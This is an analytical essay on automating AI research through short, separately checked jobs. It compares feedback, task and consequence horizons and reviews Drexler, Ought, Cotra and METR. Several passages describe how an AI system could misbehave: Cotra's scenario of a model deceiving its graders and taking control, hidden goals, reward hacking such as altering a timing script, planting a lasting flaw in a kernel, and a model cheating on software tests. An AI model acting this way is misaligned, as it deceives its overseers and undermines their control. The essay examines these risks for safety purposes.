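# Automating AI research through short, checkable jobs instead of long-horizon training

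## What is proposed and why the length of training matters

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work people do to build better AI systems: writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Some researchers propose dividing this work into many bounded jobs, instead of giving a system an entire research project and training it on how well the project turned out. Each job would have a stated input, a stated output and a limit on time and computing power. Examples include running a single experiment or writing a kernel, a small program that carries out one numerical operation on a graphics chip. Each job would also have its own checker, the program, test or person that decides whether the output is acceptable. Enough finished jobs, put together, should add up to research.

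Short jobs are more practical because training needs a great many results to learn from, and a six-month project yields only one. The proposal was motivated at least as much by safety, out of a suspicion that long projects would teach a system things nobody wanted it to learn.

### Reward, episodes and two kinds of supervision

Most of the argument depends on reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and a training program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. After a batch of attempts, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever the model did before a high reward more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the goal of training is to raise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. An action at step t gets credit only for rewards that arrive between t and T, so its effects after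 the episode ends don't count.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) sets out two answers to the question of what the reward should measure. It was published by Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Outcome-based training adjusts every earlier step to improve the final result. Neural architecture search is an example. A program tries many designs for a neural network, measures each one's error on data held back from training, and favours those with low error, without anyone needing to know why they work.

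Process-based supervision judges each step by whether it looks right to an overseer, without waiting for the result. Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer defines the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial and how high its risk of bias is. The reviewer then discards the studies that fail these checks and summarises the rest. An overseer can judge each step even if nobody ever learns whether the final advice was correct. People already trust many things on this basis. Engineers had no earlier copies of the James Webb Space Telescope to observe, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

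Dividing a system into parts does not make it process-based. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has three networks. One represents the position, one predicts what follows a move, and one estimates the position's value and suggests moves. Its developers trained all three together for reward. Ought points out that the part that looks like a model of the world therefore need not describe the world in a form a person could read. The same would apply to a research system with a planner, a coder and a reviewer if its developers trained all of them on whether the final paper did well.

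### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest early account of AI research as a collection of bounded jobs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of about 200 pages for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argued that people want services from AI, such as a translation, a proof or an aircraft design. He thought this made it unnecessary to build what writers on AI risk at the time mostly pictured, a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. A service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system might need to know a great deal of history and engineering to translate well, but its task would still end when it finished translating the text it was given.

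On this account, AI research consists of the same kind of task. Drexler lists developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. He calls these tasks loosely coupled and says that none of them requires a system that is competent at everything. He argues that if advances in AI will let people automate human tasks in general, they will also let people automate the parts of AI research still done by hand, since those are human tasks too. Better tools then speed up the making of further tools, so the whole collection improves without any component having to modify itself or pursue a goal that outlasts its task. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, as opposed to recursive self-improvement.

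The syllogism supports the conclusion that AI research will be automated like other human work, but not that the automation will come in bounded pieces. Drexler bases that second claim on his description of how research and development already looks. In 2019 he had a handful of fairly narrow examples: programs that searched for good hyperparameters (settings such as how fast a network learns), better training algorithms and better network designs. He conceded that people still had to define the options each program searched, and would have to for some time.

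He describes engineering design more concretely, as a series of stages. One component discusses with the client what to build. Another turns the informal request into a technical specification. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library stores anything that might be useful later. Every stage has an end point, and human engineers organise design in much the same way.

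Drexler's safety argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent with almost any final goal will find it useful to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent. Drexler accepts this for goals that concern the indefinite future, but a program that translates one sentence gains nothing from a new data centre. He thinks stronger optimisation should make such a program safer because it tends to remove effort wasted on anything other than the task. He also separates learning from use, since reward shapes a model during training but the finished model works without it. Developers can therefore freeze a version and test it before release.

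Drexler acknowledges that none of this is a guarantee. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, expects somebody to build the agents unless others actively prevent it, and warns that services working closely together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. His definition of a bounded service also leaves a gap, because it doesn't require the task to be short. A service with a fixed budget and a six-month deadline satisfies it, as does one that finishes in a second.

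Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, argues that the process has already begun. Researchers used to derive training gradients by hand for each family of models, until software such as Theano did it for them. Better methods of hyperparameter search often need roughly a tenth of the computation required to try every combination on a grid, and newer tools write GPU kernels. People still connect these tools, but Drexler notes that coordinating them is itself a task. He grants that easing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, though he says removing all of them would be revolutionary.

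The scheme is complete if coordination is one more bounded job. But if coordination takes a system that follows a project for months and learns from how it ends, the coordinator still needs long-horizon training (outcome-based training on episodes with many dependent steps and a late reward).

### Ought's case for short tasks

Ought reached a similar design starting from a different problem. Decades-long forecasts, policy decisions and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) show their outcomes late or never. Data is much easier to gather for work with quick results, such as Ought's examples of keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations and inventing toxic molecules. Training on outcomes would therefore improve AI systems faster at this work than at work with slow results. Ought's remedy, called factored cognition, is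 to break long tasks into "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks" that people can demonstrate or grade. The designer can divide the tasks, or the system can do it itself, because Ought treats decomposition as another subtask. Drexler treats coordination the same way, and the same doubt applies here.

Ought also observes that Drexler's services have clear roles in the larger scheme but are individually outcome-based. Drexler limits how far a system's task extends, while Ought limits what training may reward. A service that developers train on the measured speed of its kernels therefore fits Drexler's scheme but not Ought's. It may well learn reward hacking, which means scoring high with the checker without doing what the checker's designers wanted to measure. But a ten-minute episode gives it little reason to learn to act now for the sake of results next month.

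### What long projects might teach

Suppose a company trains a model on six-month research projects and bases the reward on a review panel's grade at the end. A better training algorithm raises the grade, but so does a leak of test questions into the training data in the second month, a weak baseline for comparison, or a series of progress reports that wins the panel's confidence. Because the reward depends only on the grade, training reinforces whatever led up to it. Ought argues more generally that measures of this kind cannot fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. Once systems are capable enough, the easiest way to get a high evaluation may be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institution that evaluates them.

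Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, stated this fear most fully in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains one large model by reinforcement learning, on human feedback and other measures of performance, across a wide range of hard tasks, until the model can do scientific research unaided. She assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this training method keeps working as models grow, and that the companies work hard to prevent everyday misbehaviour but take only obvious precautions against a takeover. Under those assumptions, she thinks misaligned AI will more likely than not take control from humanity.

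Cotra's story follows a model called Alex, which a company trains to be good at making creative plans for distant, open-ended goals. Alex also learns to understand its own situation accurately, including that people grade it and make systematic mistakes. When such a mistake lets a deceptive answer score higher than an honest one, training reinforces the deception. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game." If the company catches an attempt and penalizes it, Alex may only learn to be more patient. Later, the company puts many copies of Alex to work on real research and development. They change the world faster than their graders can follow, and seizing control becomes the best strategy for almost any goal Alex might have.

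The phrase "almost any" raises the problem of hidden learned goals. Training changes a model according to its behaviour, so two models that behave identically get identical rewards, whatever goes on inside them. One may run careful experiments because that is its goal. The other may have a different goal, a by-product of training, and run careful experiments because it predicts that poor work would lead the developers to retrain it. Neither the training program nor a developer who looks only at behaviour has any basis for preferring the first. Their behaviour differs when the second model meets a situation in which good behaviour no longer serves its goal. Researchers call such a process an inner optimizer, meaning a search inside the trained model for ways to reach a goal that no developer specified.

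The length of training matters because behavior that pays off only after an episode ends at step T earns no credit, and training tends to remove it if it takes effort. Winning over a reviewer brings no reward in a ten-minute job, but it can over six months. Long projects also directly reward the abilities that Cotra's story requires, which are planning far ahead and anticipating what graders will do. A training method called MONA builds on the same point. The claim is only that short training removes one strong source of pressure toward hidden goals. A model may still bring such goals from earlier training, or carry a habit from short tasks into a setting where it has long-term effects.

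Cotra reasons from a hypothetical and reports no experiment. She does not think this scenario is the most likely one, because she expects more specialisation and division of labour between models. She sets Drexler's arrangement aside to keep the story simple, though she thinks most of the argument would carry over to more complicated cases. Her essay gives a serious reason to avoid training one general system on long-horizon results, but it is much weaker evidence that a collection of systems trained on short jobs would be safe.

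### The first objections to Drexler

Rohin Shah was one of two AI safety researchers who replied to Drexler in January 2019. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) first objected to the separation of learning from use. He wrote that people worry about agents that learn or plan while they work, and that a model whose training has finished can still plan if it has an external memory to plan in. This matters for research because jobs have to leave notes, code and results for later jobs to read.

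Shah also objected that structured systems tend to lose to unified ones. In computer vision and language processing, single networks trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken earlier systems built from separate parts. He expected services to come first and a unified system to outperform them at most tasks later. Ought advocated the structured approach but feared a similar pull toward end-to-end training.

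Drexler's report answered this by asking what end-to-end training would mean for a system that must hold conversations, steer vehicles and do AI research. Somebody would have to find inputs and objectives that train all of these well, and experiments at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. Some skills are also better learned elsewhere. For example, a driving system trained only on roads will learn too little about children chasing balls, who are rare there but common on playgrounds. In emails that Shah posted with his permission, Drexler added that unified agents look more flexible and efficient because of an "illusion of simplicity", in which the opaque box hides the machinery.

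The point about transfer has not held up well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many different tasks. This criticism weakens the present proposal less than it seems, because the proposal doesn't require a separate network for every service. One general model can work through thousands of bounded jobs, with a fresh start each time and a checker at the end. But if developers trained that model on long projects, it brings the effects of that training into every short job.

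The exchange narrowed Shah's disagreement. He thought it reasonable to expect that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried about inner optimizers.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) criticized the idea of dividing work among services. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. He gave the example of writing that piece, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. This impression came from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split that understanding between services, or how a service that had it would pass it to one that wrote essays. Ngo also doubted that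 whatever combines the services could itself be bounded, because an overseer that allocates work on a large scale would need broad knowledge of the world, and probably arbitrarily long episodes in which to carry out and monitor complex plans.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer as another set of bounded services, and Drexler's report supports that reply. It lists consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading components, all limited in scope and duration. As Ngo saw, the disagreement is then about how well such a divided overseer would compete. Neither had much evidence on that. Ngo's example is one writer's introspection, and Drexler calls his list a brief sketch.

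Some AI research clearly comes in bounded pieces that can be checked. A kernel, for example, can be tested for correct output and speed. But if relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental gains, as Drexler himself says, then the work that is hard to divide will limit overall progress, and developers will have a reason to train on long projects to get it done. It is unclear whether short jobs can cover enough of AI research to make that training unnecessary.

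## Three meanings of a short task

Whether short jobs can make training on long projects unnecessary depends on what "short" means, and people use the word for three quantities. Task duration is how long a job takes, and researchers usually measure it by the time a skilled person would need. Feedback horizon is the longest possible delay between an action and the reward used to train it. Consequence horizon is how long the effects of a job's output last in the world.

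A task can be short in one sense and long in another. A one-line change to a training script takes a minute to write, but it may affect a model that people use for years. So somebody who calls an AI system safe because its tasks are short could mean three different things. A short task duration means the system needs less skill at planning and a reviewer has less to read. A short feedback horizon means training has not rewarded the system for schemes whose benefits come much later. A short consequence horizon means a bad output does little lasting damage.

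### How far back a reward reaches

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, written γ, to make later rewards count for less. It is a number between 0 and 1. Counting steps from the action in question, training tries to raise the expected value of the discounted return

G = Σ γ^t r_t = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r_t is the reward that arrives t steps later. Setting γ to 1 gives back the plain sum of rewards.

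If a reward of 1 arrived at every step forever, G would be 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ) for any γ below 1. Researchers therefore use 1/(1−γ) as a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, the number of steps over which later rewards still matter much. With γ = 0, the effective horizon is one step, and only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, it is 10 steps. A reward 10 steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and one 50 steps away keeps about half a percent. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value.

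Many research jobs have only one reward, at the end. Suppose a model spends an hour on a programming job. It takes 400 actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests, and then a checker gives the result a score R. The return credited to action number k is γ^(400−k) R. With γ = 1, every action is credited with R. The simplest training methods make all 400 actions more likely if the score was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. Many of those actions didn't affect the score, but over thousands of attempts they turn up about equally often in good and bad attempts, so their adjustments mostly cancel out. Actions that helped still become more likely overall, even if they came early.

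Discounting would shorten this reach, but the model would learn very little about how to start the job. With γ = 0.99 the first action would get about 2% of the final score, and with γ = 0.9 it would get less than a billionth of a billionth. Developers who score only the finished work therefore have a reason to keep γ at or near 1.

So an hour-long job can have a feedback horizon of 400 steps. A model has little time in an hour to win over a review panel, but 400 steps are plenty for it to alter a timing script at step 20 and collect the reward at step 400 for a program that only appears fast. The feedback horizon can also extend past the end of the job. If developers compute the reward only after waiting a month to see whether engineers still use a program, a ten-minute job has a feedback horizon of a month.

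### Three jobs compared

Tuning a kernel, debugging a crash and choosing a data mixture (the proportions of web text, code and other material that a model learns from) are all ordinary parts of AI research. Rough figures for each, assuming one plausible way of rewarding it, look like this:

| Job | Task duration | Feedback horizon | Consequence horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a kernel | About an hour | Minutes, if each version gets its own reward after a speed test | Months or years, while training runs keep using the kernel |
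| Debugging session | Six hours | Up to six hours and hundreds of actions, if the only reward comes when the crash stops | Often days, until the affected run ends |
| Choosing the data mixture for the next model | Several days, with trial runs on small models | Months, if the reward is the next model's quality | Years, including later models that learn from this one's output |

The kernel job is short in the first two senses because a person could do it quickly and a test can time each version as soon as it is written. It is long in the third sense because the code stays in use. If the kernel makes a small numerical error that the test misses, the error will affect every model that a company trains with it. The feedback horizon would also grow to the whole hour if the developers rewarded only the best version at the end.

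Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task similar to the kernel job. The company gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to speed this code up as much as it can without breaking any of the tests that the original version passed. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test shows what the models can do, but it doesn't show what kind of reward taught them to do it.

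Anthropic also gives a debugging example in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated the cause, an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. In human time the job was longer, normally two to three days, but if Anthropic had trained a model on it with a single reward for the confirmed fix, the feedback horizon would have been about two hours.

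### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of task duration is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's duration, t, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which amounts to

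P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h.

"Half the time" is an average over very different tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and always failed on another third. METR also requires each task to be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon doesn't measure how finely a large team could divide a long task.

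The values have risen fast. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate the upper limit precisely.

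In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

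METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This latest value is second-hand, and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 has a firmer source, but its interval is too wide to support strong conclusions.

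The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

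METR's time horizon does not show how long a model can run unattended. METR says so, and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show how developers trained the model, because METR tests a finished model and the calculation doesn't depend on when rewards arrived during training. A model with a 12-hour time horizon could have learned entirely from ten-minute episodes, or from episodes lasting days.

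METR's time horizon also doesn't transfer directly to research inside a company. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences from real work that METR acknowledged: every task is scored automatically, none involves other agents, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. Longer tasks therefore take more time but still have hardly any consequence horizon, because the output isn't used for anything after it is scored.

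OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, well below a work week. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for systems that serve models to users.

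In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard of 80% success. He gets about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. After allowing for a tenfold difference, the extrapolations are still three or four times higher. For planning short jobs, the companies' own records are probably the better guide to what an agent can finish today, while METR's chart is more useful for the trend.

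### The horizon that matters for safety

Ajeya Cotra argues that long projects can teach a model to deceive its graders. Her argument concerns the feedback horizon. Task duration matters only indirectly, because developers often give the reward when a job ends, so a shorter job usually brings an earlier reward.

The consequence horizon matters for a different danger. A model that already had a hidden goal could use a one-hour kernel job to plant a flaw that lasts for years. The short feedback horizon would not prevent this, so someone would have to catch the flaw by checking the kernel.

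Writers on the subject have often confused these meanings. Drexler's "bounded times" limit how long a service works, but not how long its reward may take to arrive. Ought's phrase "short-horizon tasks" makes it easy to assume that work that is quick to do is also quick to judge. That is true of many kernels, but choosing a data mixture may take days, and judging the choice by its results may take months.

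The vocabulary of AI evaluation adds to the confusion. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 mainly on "difficult, long-horizon tasks". One was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where every attempt produces a time as soon as it finishes. Anthropic says METR found that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like running time, but METR measured how long the tasks take humans. Without knowing when the reward arrives and what it depends on, a reader can't conclude from such figures that developers already train on long projects, or from a company's promise to assign only one-hour jobs that its models have no long-range incentives.

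Developers have more control over the feedback horizon than over the other two. They can reward the choice of a data mixture using small trial runs, which give results within days, instead of waiting for the next model. But a mixture that works well in small models may work badly at full size. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Keeping the feedback horizon short for such work means relying on an early substitute for the real result. Even then, notes passed from one job to the next can make the overall process long again.

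## Dividing AI research into jobs

To keep rewards early, developers need a list of the jobs in AI research and a way to sort them by how quickly each gives a result and how trustworthy that result is.

### Listing the work

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations in the United States and their tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything such a researcher does.

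Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers watching training runs and fixing problems as they appear, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. For "Run", the input might be a benchmark and its supporting code, and the output might be a set of final results.

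Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also considered sorting the tasks by stage of training, but then "write code for an experiment" would have appeared under every stage.

The list came from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch calls it a first attempt. It also describes how people do research now. A human team needs someone to write a memo on the main findings, but a group of AI systems might share them some other way. If AI systems make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, the list won't cover that work.

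### How much of the work AI already does

Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. Anthropic later adopted the scale and labelled the levels AL0 to AL5:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2, "assists" | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of it and reviews everything |
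| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5, "autonomous" | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch admits that its ratings are subjective. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, apply the scale to the company's work for the R&D Automation Index, which appeared in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index is a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic plans to publish new figures regularly.

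Claude was at the "leads" level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none of it was fully autonomous. Mint explains that to reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human help.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figures. If it did so equally in February and August, the rise between them would be more credible than either month's figure. A percentage of tasks also depends on how the work is divided. If every task counts equally, splitting one automated task into ten raises the percentage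 without changing the work.

A more basic limitation for designing a programme of short jobs is that the index measures how much of the work people still do but gives little indication of how hard it is to tell good work from bad. At AL4 a person approves the output, which might take thirty seconds or occupy a senior researcher for a whole afternoon.

### Sorting jobs by how easy they are to check

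Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a more useful basis for sorting in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). His argument suggests four questions to ask about each job:

1. Can someone state in advance what would count as success? "Return the same numbers in half the time" is clear enough. "Find out why the model is bad at long documents" isn't.
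2. How much does one check cost, counting machine time and the hours of any expert who has to look?
3. Do many small improvements add up? A program that fails 500 tests can improve one test at a time. Greenblatt thinks this works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once.
4. Does the job need a new idea, meaning one that isn't already on the internet?

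Greenblatt uses "ES" for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and "ESNI" for ES tasks that also require few new ideas. He thinks AI systems can do enormous ESNI tasks because they can write a set of tests and then keep improving their program against it. They make plenty of bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and the systems try again.

For March 2026, he guessed that publicly available models could succeed half the time on ESNI tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the time horizon on METR's tasks. He based the guess partly on his own attempts to automate large projects. He expects a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability.

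Easy checking lets companies train models on a task, and can also let a model check its own work as it goes. Some jobs have only the first advantage. For example, developers can immediately score a model's prediction about an experiment they have already run, but the model can't check that prediction while working. Greenblatt thinks the gap between ES tasks and jobs like this is much larger than the gap between these jobs and ones that are hard for anyone to check. If so, developers should put a lot of effort into building checkers that the model can run itself.

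Not much AI research passes all four questions. Greenblatt says that machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive experiments to check it or good judgement to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. He does list some work that fits:

- writing a fast version of an experiment or network design from a precise description, with a slow version known to be correct for comparison
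- building straightforward internal tools
- trying different prompts, or different software around a model, when a good and cheap benchmark exists
- optimising some applications of AI, inside the company or for customers

Some very small training experiments might qualify too, though a shortage of good ideas may limit their value.

Much of the work of speeding up a full-sized training run doesn't qualify, even though it resembles the first item on the list, because checking it takes expensive experiments and some of the changes affect what the model learns. For example, letting parts of a run get further out of step with each other may save time, but someone then has to find out whether the model got worse. Greenblatt is unsure about collecting and processing data, and about building environments for reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. It isn't easy to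 tell whether an environment is reasonable, and nobody is sure how much harm it does if a fair number of them are flawed.

Two years earlier, AI researchers had divided the work differently. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed researchers for Epoch about their work and what AI might take over. They thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding. They saw reasoning, novelty and reliability as the main difficulties. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once AI systems could solve the engineering evaluations that existed then.

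Greenblatt's fourth question separates engineering from ideas, as Owen's interviewees did, but his second question also divides engineering itself. Writing a small kernel and changing a company's biggest training run are both engineering, but only the kernel can be checked with few resources. The interviewees asked for evaluations with more open-ended tasks and finer measures of reliability, so they already suspected that existing evaluations missed something important.

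Greenblatt initially estimated, though not confidently, that very strong performance on ESNI tasks alone would speed up AI research moderately until companies hit another bottleneck. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre judgement who worked extremely fast could still make a large difference.

Later evidence suggests that AI's overall effect is larger than Greenblatt expected. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research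 probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

This is only weak evidence that easily checked jobs are enough, because AI systems also help with other kinds of work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't tell which jobs produced the speedup.

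### How small the jobs can be

A project can be easy to check as a whole and still be hard to divide. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Greenblatt with a way to measure how hard a project is to divide. The measure is the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish the project if each could work on it for only T hours.

Rewriting an existing program has a small T if the original is available and has a full set of tests. A newcomer with a few days can pick one failing test, look at how the original program handles that case, write the missing code and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. The next person can pick another test. Contributors coordinate mostly through the list of failing tests, so nobody has to understand the whole project. Finding security flaws is also easy to divide, since people can look in different places and then concentrate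 on the best leads.

Christiano expects such a crowd would make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain. He sees roughly the same failures when AI systems rewrite programs. Christiano thinks the smallest T could well be a few days or a week for the tasks that impressed Greenblatt, even though one person would need months or a year. Greenblatt agreed this was reasonably likely.

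Christiano thinks AI does well on these very long tasks mainly because they are easy to divide and delegate, and less because developers can train on them. He therefore expects weaker results on work that a crowd of newcomers couldn't do. This is encouraging for the proposal to train only on short jobs, but only for projects with a small T. Richard Ngo objected to Drexler that writing an essay required him to keep an overall impression in mind. Ngo was in effect claiming that some work has a T almost as long as the work itself.

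Greenblatt objected that an unlimited supply of labour is a poor comparison for an AI system with a limited budget. In his version, an AI system has a one-week horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before being replaced. The team's total labour can't exceed about 100 times what the project would normally need. If a project normally takes 1,000 hours and each member works ten, the limit is 100,000 hours, or 10,000 people. Without a limit, the team could use absurd methods, such as having an enormous crowd try changes at random.

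Even with the limit, a project can pass this test and still waste a lot of labour. Suppose each newcomer needs nine hours to read the notes and has one hour left for useful work. The project then takes ten times the normal labour, which is still far below the limit. AI systems may lose less time this way. Greenblatt thinks they are already extremely good, compared with people, at absorbing a complicated situation from clear notes. He thinks an AI system with a horizon of about a week on this measure could speed up AI research a lot, but he is unsure how much of the work could still be done if it were divided so heavily. Neither he nor Christiano measured T for an actual research project.

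### A worked example

Take the project "make a small language model train to a fixed loss in less time". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fixed loss on text held back from training means a fixed level of quality. This resembles the public training contest that METR adapted for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Assume that a run takes five minutes on a fixed set of chips. One reasonable division gives ten jobs:

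| Job | How to check the output | Cheap checker? | New idea needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules and the timing script | An expert looks for mistakes and ways to cheat | No | No |
| 2. Reproduce the starting time | Run the code several times and compare with the record | Yes | No |
| 3. Find which operations take the most time | Repeat the measurement and see whether the parts add up to the total | Yes | No |
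| 4. Write a faster kernel for the slowest one | Compare its output with the old kernel's, then time it | Yes | Rarely |
| 5. Stop the chips from waiting for data | Confirm that the same text arrives in the same order, then measure idle time | Yes | No |
| 6. Tune the learning rate and other settings | Repeat the full run with each setting | Yes, for large gains | No |
| 7. Propose a change to the network or the training algorithm | Build it and test it | No | Often |
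| 8. Write the code for that change from an exact description | Compare it with a slow, simple version | Yes | No |
| 9. Combine the changes that helped | Repeat the full run, leaving out one change at a time | Yes, for large gains | Rarely |
| 10. Find out whether the gains hold for larger models | Train larger models | No | Sometimes |

Seven of the ten jobs are easy to check, at least when the gains are large. Job 2 is similar to the tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic says that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

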